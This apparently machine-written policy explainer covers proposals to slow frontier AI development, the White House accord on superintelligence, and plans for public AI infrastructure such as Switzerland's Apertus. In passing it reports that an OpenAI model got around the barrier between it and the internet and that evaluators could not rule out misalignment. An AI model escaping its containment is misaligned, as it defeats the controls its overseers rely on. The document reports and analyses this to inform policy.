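Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in interesting ways, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about alignment research but a weaker reply to the 2023 letter as a whole, because the signatories also wanted time to write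 shared safety rules, which people could have done without misbehaving models to study.

**Embedded evaluators.** The outside evaluators would work inside each company, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. This is the only step that binds anyone so far, and it binds only Anthropic, which promised it voluntarily and could withdraw. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman called the step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

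Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Huamani and Chan that until companies decide on their measures and publish them, such auditing will be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of the company's research speed, which supports her point.

**Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei wants the government to grant a waiver. Altman said OpenAI does not need to wait for a waiver before addressing safety. That is true of precautions OpenAI takes alone, but an agreement with rivals about speed might well be illegal without a waiver.

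**Global coordination.** Amodei ranks possible agreements with authoritarian governments from easiest to hardest:

1. ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
2. test models for serious risks before release;
3. limit the speed of recursive self-improvement;
4. substantially slow all AI development, or even pause it.

He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast," just as Cold War limits on missiles left each side with its deterrent.

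The second step cannot gain as much time as Amodei wants without the third. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If only democratic countries slowed down, Chinese developers could reach the dangerous level of capability six to twelve months after the Americans would have, which is about half of the year or two he hopes for. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from export controls that slowed Chinese developers too.

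### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarises them, a company would have to:

- assess the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents;
- submit to tests by the government or licensed testers, with power to block training as well as release;
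- admit embedded evaluators;
- wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one;
- hold back any model that passes set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period is the most original of these. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Enforcing Casar's proposed "skinny bill" might require measuring how much research AI does, but under Amodei's rule an inspector would mainly have to check which model the researchers were using.

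Someone would still have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, unless the agency added the steps together.

The wait would also delay progress by less than its full length. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Häggström calculates would add 84 days over six more generations of models. He assumes that no progress happens during the wait, but researchers could keep using the previous model. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of W days delays progress by only W × (1 − 1/s) days. The table gives the total delay over six generations.

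| Speed of research with each new model, compared with the last | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 19 days | 83 days | 125 days |
| 2 times | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| 5 times | 67 days | 288 days | 432 days |
| Research stops during the wait | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |

The rule delays progress most when a new model speeds up research most, which is when a delay is most useful. But even the 90-day wait would add a year over six generations only if each model roughly tripled the speed of research. The rule is mainly useful for limiting how often AI can improve AI. New models could begin contributing to their successors at most about four times a year with a 90-day wait, and up to 26 times with a 14-day wait.

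The last principle could amount to a pause, because if safety research stalled, the government would have to hold back the next model until the research moved forward again. Amodei nevertheless opposes a stop or a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". The company would first have to reach a conclusion that could destroy most of its own value.

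Amodei's argument is weaker when he calls a pause infeasible but hopes for an international speed limit, which would be harder to verify. Inspectors can check whether a training run has stopped by counting chips and measuring electricity use. To enforce a waiting period, they would have to know which model a laboratory's researchers were using. Embedded evaluators could find this out in California, but it is hard to imagine China admitting American evaluators or the United States admitting Chinese ones.

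### What the companies signed at the White House

On 29 September, less than three weeks after Amodei's first essay, he and five other technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document carries the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Mascellino sets out its four layers of controls:

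- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

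The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but this slightly overstates the similarity, since an outside auditor need not work on site or see how a model is trained day by day. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. Such controls had not stopped OpenAI's model from getting around the barrier between it and the internet.

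### Is slower safe enough?

People who want a ban think pacing leaves the danger in place. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and writes, "You need to stop the car!" He first took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after the 14-day offer.

Whether he is right depends on how early developers can detect danger. A slower pace is safe if it leaves them time to stop once they detect a danger, but no pace is safe if they can't detect it until the harm occurs. Amodei is relying on tests and evaluators to give enough warning, and the evidence that they will is mixed. Investigators learned a great deal from the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI took a week to notice it, and METR did not think Anthropic's methods could confidently rule out misalignment. This is a strong reason to doubt that a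 14-day wait is enough, but it does not show that every slowdown would fail, particularly one in which a regulator could block the next model.

Other critics ask why the companies don't just stop. Häggström is among those who want them to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, while Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has defended it.

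If Anthropic stopped alone, the direct gain would be small, because its American rivals are usually no more than a few months behind. Amodei also thinks it would lose its influence over them. He has new recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Altman's quick endorsement of embedded evaluators is some evidence of this influence. But Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, so the strategy adds to the danger it is meant to reduce.

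The case for stopping alone therefore rests mostly on the second half of SURA. If a leading company gave up its business because it thought the work was too dangerous, governments might believe the warning. No leading company has tried this, so nobody knows whether they would.

Governments could also slow AI without waiting for the companies to agree. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, considers the necessary coordination "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggests making companies more responsible for the risks their technology creates and limiting data centres' access to electricity and water. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public movement that wants to press governments for an international agreement to slow AI down.

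### Would the leaders be writing rules for their rivals?

Altman, Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed Amodei's September plan within hours, according to Parekh. The quick agreement among competitors made some people suspicious. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies from one country would decide how fast the technology advances, "behind an antitrust waiver".

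Critics are only partly right that such rules would protect the leading companies. Amodei's rules would not apply to companies well behind the frontier, and a speed limit holds back the leaders first, which gives firms like Cohere time to catch up. But a firm that did catch up would have to pay for audits, evaluators and heavy security without the leaders' revenue. The tighter export controls Amodei wants would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, whatever his motives. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who opposed the September plan, has the opposite commercial interest, because export controls reduce Nvidia's sales.

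Gomez's objection is strongest against the September version, in which companies would agree on the limits among themselves with government support. In the November version, legislation would set the rules and a public agency could lengthen the waiting period. The agency would still depend on the companies for much of its information, but the companies could not set the limits in private.

### What the companies have done since September

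Anthropic kept its one firm promise by agreeing in October to give METR access. In November it went further, postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and pausing the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

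These measures put Anthropic at a real disadvantage in an industry where rivals are a few months apart, but Amodei calls them experiments, so Anthropic can end them when it likes. The waiting period he recommends for everyone is also four to six times as long as the one he has adopted.

OpenAI put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. The leading companies supported a slower pace in September but did not commit to any particular speed, so they did not break their word when they kept releasing new models during the autumn.

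Anthropic's delays do not seem to have alarmed investors. Its shares were up about 8 percent early on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the waiting period. One morning's trading proves little, but it does not suggest that shareholders will punish any company that slows down. Investors may think that six weeks is too short to matter. Anthropic says it will postpone training again if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by January.

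## What does it mean to treat AI as public infrastructure?

People who call AI public infrastructure agree that a few companies should not control it alone, but they use the phrase to mean at least four different plans. Some would cost a government billions of dollars and others very little, so someone can reasonably support one and oppose the rest.

### Four plans with one name

A public option is a service that a public body runs alongside private ones. The journalist Ezra Klein has proposed a government-developed model that would compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The government has no business in AI* (2026) opposes the idea, noting that Americans already doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that a public option could guarantee everyone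 access and set a standard for private services to beat. It would put pressure on those services only if people wanted to use it.

Other advocates want a shared stock of open data, software and models that anyone can use, copy and change. This doesn't require a public service, but a large model is of little use to people who can't afford the computers to run it. The position paper *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) therefore calls for public funding to run and adapt models as well as train them.

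Utility regulation leaves AI in private hands but makes companies serve everyone on fair terms, as electricity suppliers must. In *AI as Public Infrastructure*, İbrahimov (2025) proposes a related approach suited to countries that import their AI. A country would score each sector of its economy, partly on how essential AI has become there, and impose stricter duties on the AI in a sector once it passes a threshold. İbrahimov thinks small states should aim for "governed dependence" on foreign systems because they cannot realistically become independent of them.

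The most ambitious plan would provide AI to the whole world. *Public AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes the ultimate goal as "a globally accessible digital public good". A national public option might do little to achieve this, because a government that pays for data centres will probably reserve them for its own residents. People in other countries could easily obtain open models, but they would still need access to computers that can run them.

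Plans to treat AI as public infrastructure can conflict. Some interviewees in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) wanted a government or nonprofit to host and regulate open AI so that everyone, including poor and disabled people, could use it safely. But in the open-source tradition, nobody should interfere with what users do. A public body has to choose, because it cannot enforce safeguards on a model that people have downloaded, and if it keeps the model on its own servers, it decides who may use it and how.

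### Which parts of AI are public goods?

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Street lighting is a standard example. Only part of AI fits this definition.

| | Easy to exclude people | Hard to exclude people |
|---|---|---|
| Use leaves as much for others | A model that a company keeps on its own servers | An open-weight model or open dataset |
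| Use leaves less for others | Time on AI chips | A free chatbot with no limits on use, at busy times |

A trained model is a file, and copying it costs almost nothing. Running it takes chips and electricity, and computing capacity being used to answer one person's question can't be used for another's at the same time. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) makes the same distinction and suggests managing computing capacity as a smart grid manages electricity, with prices that shape demand. For example, a public provider could charge less at night for work that isn't urgent. The paper also calls for rules to stop wealthy users from buying better access while everyone else's service gets worse.

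Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $12 per user a year to run, and has 10 million users. To recover all its costs in one year, the provider must charge each user $22, of which $12 covers running the model and $10 covers training. That price excludes people who value a year's use at between $12 and $22, even though serving them would cost less than the service is worth to them. If the provider charges $12 instead, these people can afford the service, but the public must pay the $100 million training cost.

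Whether this is a good use of public money depends partly on how many people join. Suppose 4 million do, and the value they put on the service is spread evenly between $12 and $22. They gain $5 each on average, or $20 million in total. The original users save $100 million, but taxpayers lose the same amount, so that part only transfers money. Raising taxes also discourages some work and investment. If this costs the economy an extra 20 cents per dollar of tax, the subsidy loses $20 million, which cancels the new users' gain.

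A private company can also serve some of these people without a subsidy, by charging businesses more than students or by offering a limited free version. The case for public funding is weaker when companies can do this well.

The case also depends heavily on market size. In the table, training and running costs stay the same and only the number of users changes.

| Users | Training cost per user | Price that recovers all costs in a year |
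|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $1,012 |
| 1 million | $100 | $112 |
| 10 million | $10 | $22 |
| 100 million | $1 | $13 |
| 1 billion | 10 cents | $12.10 |

If a model has a billion users, public funding for its training would lower the price by 10 cents and attract very few new users. If it has a million users, the funding would cut the price from $112 to $12, and without it a company might not build the model at all. This argument for public funding is therefore weak for a popular general chatbot and much stronger for a model that serves a language with a million speakers or researchers who study a rare disease.

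The Public AI Network (2024) wants public AI to be available "for free or at-cost". In the example, "at cost" could mean $12 or $22. If the service were free, people who valued it at $3 would use it even though it costs $12 to provide, which is wasteful unless their use also benefits others, as education often does.

Governments also have to pay to run the model, which costs $120 million a year for 10 million users. This is more than the cost of training, so a government that funds only the training covers less than half of the first year's costs. The Public AI Network reports that some public-interest developers release their models openly because they have no public computers to run them on. These developers then depend on outside funding, while the companies that host their models make the profit.

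### The main blueprints

The Public AI Network's paper of 2024 sets three conditions for calling AI public:

- Public access: everyone can afford the capabilities that people need to take part in public life.
- Public accountability: the public has ultimate control over what developers build.
- Permanent public goods: the system has lasting funding, and no private company can take it over.

The last condition comes from experience with websites such as Twitter and Reddit, which offered nearly free access, attracted billions of hours of unpaid contributions and later restricted what people could do. The network does not insist on state ownership. Philanthropists or private partners could pay to build a system, provided they could not later take control of it.

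Under these conditions, public bodies could provide inputs to AI, such as computing power and datasets, or complete services that compete with OpenAI's. They could also build things that markets neglect, such as a free AI doctor. The definition is broad enough to attract many supporters, but it does little to help a finance minister choose between funding a set of voice recordings and funding a national rival to ChatGPT, which could cost thousands of times as much.

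In May 2025 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and the think tank Open Future offered a more practical plan in *Public AI*, the white paper that the OECD article summarises (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025). The paper considers whether a system is open to everyone, serves public goals and is under public control. It then places AI projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness".

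| Level | Example | Openness | Public purpose | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commercial components | PyTorch, software that Meta released for building AI | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2. Commercial infrastructure | Hugging Face's site for sharing models | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3. Public computing | The European Union's AI Factories | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
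| 4. Public components | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of voice recordings | High | Moderate to high | High |
| 5. Complete systems on commercial computers | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI | High | Moderate to high | Low over computing |
| 6. Complete public systems | Spain's Alia language model | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The gradient is useful for finding what a project lacks. A public supercomputer, for instance, becomes more open if its owner gives computing time to projects that publish their results. But public control is high at level 4 and low at level 5, so a project could move up the gradient while the public lost control of it. A policymaker can learn more from the three separate ratings than from the level.

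Sieker and colleagues recommend pursuing three pathways together, for compute, data and models. Governments would give open-source developers and researchers access to public computing, without trying to match the largest companies' spending. The data pathway would produce high-quality datasets for everyone, with controlled access to sensitive material such as medical records. The model pathway would support small specialised models and at least one "capstone" model, fully open and nearly as capable as the best commercial ones. A public institution, or more likely a network of them, would coordinate this work.

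Sieker and colleagues also say that public policy should not aim to compete with commercial systems. That is hard to reconcile with the capstone model, which would have to keep up with companies that spend far more. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) face this difficulty in *European Public AI*, a brief that applies the plan to the European Union. They want a family of open European models that are "state of the art" but accept that matching the strongest commercial models "may not be feasible – or even desirable".

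They answer that being first matters less than it did, because distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs) can produce a capable system for relatively little money. They also argue that many public uses don't need extreme amounts of computing. This is convincing for translating official forms, but less so for defending hospitals against cyberattacks, where the attackers may have the best model available. A developer who relies on distillation also needs someone else to build the stronger model first.

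Tarkowski and Sieker define Europe's "sovereignty" modestly, as the ability to keep essential services going under stress. For example, European companies might run the computers for hospitals and defence inside the EU while buying the chips abroad. To afford more capable models, Europe could share computers, data and costs with countries such as Canada, South Korea, Brazil and India.

The brief treats AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will be large but gradual. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would reject that premise, because a plan for catching up slowly makes little sense if someone may build superintelligence within a few years. But a ban could make the European plan easier to carry out. If the law stopped companies from training more powerful models, public developers could eventually match the existing ones.

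The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at an American law school, combines public provision with utility regulation. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the US government to own data centres, train models and hire its own experts. They also want three kinds of rule for private companies:

- Structural separation would stop one company from controlling several stages of AI production, as American law once stopped railways from owning the coal they carried.
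- Non-discrimination would make chip makers, cloud companies and model developers serve all customers on equal terms.
- Limits on foreign ownership would protect parts of the industry that matter to national security.

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the two halves of the plan, public capacity and regulation, reinforce each other. A government that can do the work itself can refuse a contractor's high price, and regulation keeps several contractors in business for when the government does need one. They also worry about dependence on individuals, and cite Elon Musk's refusal to provide his Starlink satellite service for a Ukrainian attack.

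Separation would drastically change some companies. Google might have to split into three, because it designs AI chips, rents out computing power and trains its own models. Strict non-discrimination could also conflict with safety. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release and chose which customers could have it. A rule requiring equal service would need an exception for such cases, and a regulator would then have to judge whether a company was restricting access to protect the public or to protect its own market.

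Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, criticised the Vanderbilt plan in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024). His most practical objection is that leading AI engineers can earn far more in industry than governments usually pay, while Sitaraman and Pascal expect to attract "a more affordable mission-driven staff". He adds that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation have run successful public supercomputing programmes for decades by working with contractors, without owning every stage of production. This is a good argument against doing everything in-house, but not against public AI in general, since both agencies use public money to provide computing for public purposes.

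Governments use the term "public AI" loosely. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* lists four approaches governments take: outsourcing, collaboration across networks, fusion of state and company, and public options. Because outsourcing is one of these, an official who promises "public AI" may plan to pay a private company for it.

### Is AI like a road or a power grid?

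According to the newsletter article *"So what, kinda like a bridge, but for AI"?*, companies usually built infrastructure such as roads, railways, and electricity and telephone networks where they could make money, which left other places without it. Monopolies made services expensive, while competition could leave a country with incompatible systems, such as railways with different track widths.

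Access to AI depends less on distance than access to electricity did, when companies had to lay a cable to each village. Anyone with an internet connection can use a model that runs on another continent. Price, language and government policy are more likely than distance to keep people from using AI, and building more local data centres would not solve all of these problems.

AI also goes out of date much faster. A bridge can last for 50 years or more, but developers replace their best models within months. In the earlier example, a model that stayed useful for five years could recover its costs at a price of $14 instead of $22, and one that lasted 20 years could do so at $12.50. If people want a new model every year, a government that promises to pay for training will have to spend $100 million a year indefinitely.

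Advocates can answer that good datasets, software and trained staff remain useful when a model is replaced. Tarkowski and Sieker want public money to maintain the software libraries that much of the industry uses, and France has committed €32 million to one of them, scikit-learn. Training costs are also falling. If Anson Ho's guess that they fall tenfold each year is right, a public developer that stayed a year behind could spend about $10 million to train a model that costs $100 million today, though its users might by then prefer a newer commercial model.

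The strongest economic reason for running electricity grids as public utilities is that they are natural monopolies, meaning one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. The Public AI Network says large AI models tend the same way, and arithmetic seems to support it. Suppose training a model costs $100 million and serving 10 million users costs $120 million a year. Two companies that each train a model and share the users would spend a total of $320 million in a year, while one company serving everyone would spend $220 million.

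But the waste per user is small in a large market. If a billion people use AI, a duplicate training run costing $5 billion adds $5 per person, and in return they get a choice of models from companies that must keep improving to retain customers. A second set of power lines down every street would cost far more and carry the same electricity.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) also argue in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* that developers now compete to build the best virtual environments in which models can learn by doing, rather than to gather the most training data. If so, a huge stock of data gives a company less protection from newcomers than it once did. Lockwood called the industry fiercely competitive in 2024, and by late 2026 several American companies were still only months apart. This is strong evidence against a natural monopoly in models, at least so far.

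The Public AI Network expects competition to weaken later. Companies now sell AI cheaply, sometimes at a loss, and the network thinks they will raise prices or cut quality once customers depend on them. Other online services have done this, but for AI it is still a prediction. A public option would insure against it, and its value as insurance depends on how easily people can switch between private models.

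Advocates have a better case about chips and cloud computing. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and three American companies control more than 65 percent of the European cloud market, according to Tarkowski and Sieker. But a public alternative is hardest to build here, because it needs the most money and a global supply chain. The OECD article accepts that some dependence on commercial suppliers is unavoidable. For chips, then, utility regulation looks more practical than a public option.

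Regulation might also do harm. Goldstein and Salib argue that companies innovate partly because they hope for some market power, so rules against monopoly could raise prices and lower quality in the long run. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that Bell Labs, AT&T's research division, was highly innovative while the government regulated AT&T's prices. Bell Labs is a good counterexample to the claim that regulation prevents innovation, but AT&T was a monopoly, so its success does not support splitting companies up.

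Lockwood also points out that an electricity company has to be near its customers, while an AI company can move abroad. A government could respond by regulating everyone who sells AI in its territory, wherever their computers are. A large market such as the United States could probably enforce that rule, but companies might stop selling in a small country.

The comparison with roads and electricity is weakest where AI produces content. An electricity company does not decide what people do with the current, but whoever runs a chatbot decides how it answers a question about abortion and whether it will help someone draft a complaint against the government. The Public AI Network's comparison with the BBC is closer, because a broadcaster also makes such choices, and a charter can protect it from politicians. But bias would be harder to find in a chatbot, because it gives millions of private answers,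 while anyone can watch a broadcast and object to it.

AI can also make decisions that officials would otherwise make, such as ruling on claims for disability benefits. People whose claims are denied need an explanation and a way to appeal. The Public AI Network proposes letting people contest automated decisions and opt out of AI services. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the US government has spied on civil-rights leaders, and they call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight of public AI.

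Sieker and colleagues offer a way to save part of the comparison. They borrow the legal scholar Brett Frischmann's definition of infrastructure as "shared means to many ends" and distinguish it from systems that carry out particular tasks. A general model that hospitals, schools and companies adapt for their own purposes fits the definition, while a system that decides benefit claims does not. But the developers' choices still affect everything that others build with the general model. If the model were open, people could change those choices, though they could also remove the safeguards. A public body that published several open models would give people more choice than a single official chatbot could.

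## What have governments built so far, and how good is it?

Governments have so far been better at buying computing power than at producing AI that many people use. They have paid for tens of thousands of AI chips, and researchers have trained some respectable language models on them, but no public model comes close to the best private ones. The five programmes below differ greatly in size and progress.

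| Programme | Public support | AI chips | Who may use them | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland: Apertus | Over 10 million chip-hours on a public supercomputer, plus university funds | 10,752 in the Alps supercomputer | Researchers; anyone can use the finished models | Apertus 1.0 and 1.5, with over 4 million downloads by September 2026 |
| European Union: AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–27, covering all EU-backed supercomputing | About 24,000 in the largest machine, JUPITER | Researchers, start-ups and other companies, by application | 19 sites chosen by October 2025; several small language models |
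| India: IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion over five years | Over 38,000 by late 2025, all privately owned | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies, at a discount | Cheap computing; Indian-language models from the company Sarvam |
| United States: National AI Research Resource pilot | Existing agency budgets and company donations | None of its own | Researchers and teachers, by application | Served over 400 research teams by August 2025 |
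| California: CalCompute | Nothing for construction | None | Undecided | A plan |

### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is probably the best test yet of whether public institutions can train a large model themselves. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released the first version in September 2025. They trained the larger of its two original models, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at a time (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., *Apertus*, 2025).

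The main training run took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12–18 million at commercial rates of $2–3 per chip-hour. The supercomputing centre contributed over 10 million chip-hours to Apertus and related models, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*. That is about a tenth of what the Alps supercomputer could supply in a year if every chip ran constantly, a large enough share for other Swiss scientists to notice. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledges that people disagree about how to share it.

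Apertus is a medium-sized model by the standards of the proposed bans. It took 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would not cover it, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have forbidden it. The treaty would also have blocked the update to version 1.5. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the developers trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more tokens. That implies about nine times as much further training as the draft allows for an existing model.

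Apertus is much more open than an ordinary open-weight model. Its developers published the training code, data-preparation scripts and copies of the model from different stages of training, so outsiders can check how they made it. They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and removed those sites from older copies of the web too. During training, they didn't score the model on some tokens, which stops it from learning to recite whole passages.

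The developers of Apertus documented version 1.0 better than version 1.5. AIAL, an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin, gave the summary of version 1.0's training data 93 percent for transparency. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* gave the newer version's summary 54 percent. The main complaint was that the developers said they used web crawlers but did not describe how they used them.

Apertus's openness lowers its quality. The table compares the original 70-billion-parameter Apertus chat model with three older models on tests run by the Apertus team. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is also fully open. Llama and Qwen are open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba.

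| Percent correct | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge in many languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Short programming tasks | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Common sense in many languages | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

A lack of computing power does not explain these gaps. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama on about the same amount of text as Apertus, using around 7 million chip-hours. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models, unlike Apertus, had an extra stage of training on problems with checkable answers. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a government programme that has adapted Apertus, attributes the gaps to the restrictions on data. Both explanations are plausible, and the scores are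 consistent with either.

Comparisons with the leading models of late 2026 are harder to find. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, has a page on the original Apertus 70B Instruct but gives the model no score on its current index. When the Swiss AI Initiative released version 1.5 in July 2026, it promised in *Apertus v1.5 8B* to publish full benchmark results in the following weeks.

The most useful outside evidence comes from Liip, a Zurich agency that runs a chatbot for questions about the city. Liip ran one version of the chatbot on Apertus and another on OpenAI's smaller, cheaper models. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports the results, which the company's software scored automatically.

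| Model | Released | Good answers to real users | Average mark on 20 test questions (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 70% | 4.90 |
| Apertus 1.0 | September 2025 | 40% | 4.40 |
| Apertus 1.5 | July 2026 | 59% | 4.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 87% | 5.15 |

Apertus improved a lot in ten months but still did slightly worse than a small OpenAI model that was two years older. Federico Magnolfi, who works with Apertus at the Swiss company Artificialy, similarly estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. "Two years is enormous in a sector that advances every three months," he said.

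The test was somewhat unfair to Apertus. Its version of the chatbot used weaker search software to find relevant city documents. When someone asked who the mayor was, Apertus 1.5 replied that the documents it was given did not contain the name, which was probably true. Liip also gave Apertus only half as much source text as it gave Luna, because Apertus costs about four times as much per token.

People do use Apertus, although nobody knows how many. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) reports that Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office. Bajour, a Basel news outlet, uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their minds, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus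 1.5* (2026). The four million downloads don't show how many people use the model, because one developer can download it many times and others may never use it.

Apertus's developers had little direct contact with users for the first year. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) describes a partnership, announced in September 2026, that gives them direct feedback from everyday use for the first time. OpenAI has been learning from ChatGPT's users since 2022, a considerable advantage that a private developer gets at no extra cost.

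### Public computing in Europe, India and the United States

The European Union's AI factories combine public supercomputers with staff who help start-ups and researchers train models. They grew out of a joint European supercomputing programme that had nine publicly owned machines in service by May 2025 (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025, *The Global Rise of Public AI*). The largest European machine, JUPITER in Germany, has more than twice as many AI chips as the Swiss supercomputer Alps.

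The planned gigafactories are much bigger. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five of them, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Private investors would pay for much of the construction. A gigafactory could train far larger models than Europe's public bodies have produced, but someone would still have to decide which models to train.

That decision has been a weakness in Europe. Several countries have used public machines to train small models of their own, and the Apertus team tested some of them. On a general-knowledge test where random guessing gets 25 percent, Apertus scored 69.6, Spain's Salamandra 52.4, Germany's Teuken 49.0 and Italy's Minerva 30.7. EuroLLM, a joint European project, scored 65.3. It also beat Apertus at competition mathematics, by 38.0 percent to 30.8, with less than a third of the parameters, although it did worse on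 easier problems. These results suggest that Europe would get better models by making fewer of them, though national models may have other benefits, such as training local engineers.

India's government rents chips from companies, ten of which had offered a total of more than 18,000 by January 2025. The companies keep the chips and sell time on them at a discount for an initial 36 months. Sitaraman and Parek report a concern that the scheme favours chips near the end of their lives, because the lowest bidders get the first allocations. Renting still makes financial sense, because at the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an Nvidia H100, buying 38,000 similar chips would have used almost the whole five-year budget, leaving little for electricity, data or training.

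In January 2026 the office of India's Principal Scientific Adviser explained the reasoning behind such schemes in a white paper on democratising access to AI infrastructure. The paper treats computing, data and models as a shared national resource that people outside the largest companies and cities should be able to afford. India's scheme lowers the price of computing, but the country will not own the chips when the contracts end, so access will remain cheap only as long as the government keeps paying.

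The US National AI Research Resource is still a pilot. In 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, but the pilot that began in 2024 mainly passes on computing time and software that others lend or donate. Of the 36 kinds of resource that researchers could apply for in November 2024, private companies such as Amazon, Google and OpenAI provided 16. The pilot may be very useful to a researcher who needs a few weeks on a large machine, but it gives the government no new computers, and the companies can stop donating.

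CalCompute would be a public computing centre for California, ideally within the University of California. It was first proposed in a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53, a 2025 law, revived it by requiring a consortium to submit a design by 1 January 2027, if the legislature funded the work. New York has moved faster, switching on the first chips of its Empire AI programme in October 2024. The programme is worth $490 million, including contributions from universities and private partners, but only researchers at member institutions can use the chips.

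### How much of public AI is private?

The four approaches to public AI mentioned in the previous section come from Sitaraman and Parek, who compared nine governments. Many countries combine them:

- In outsourced provision, the government buys or borrows what companies already have, as India and the US pilot do.
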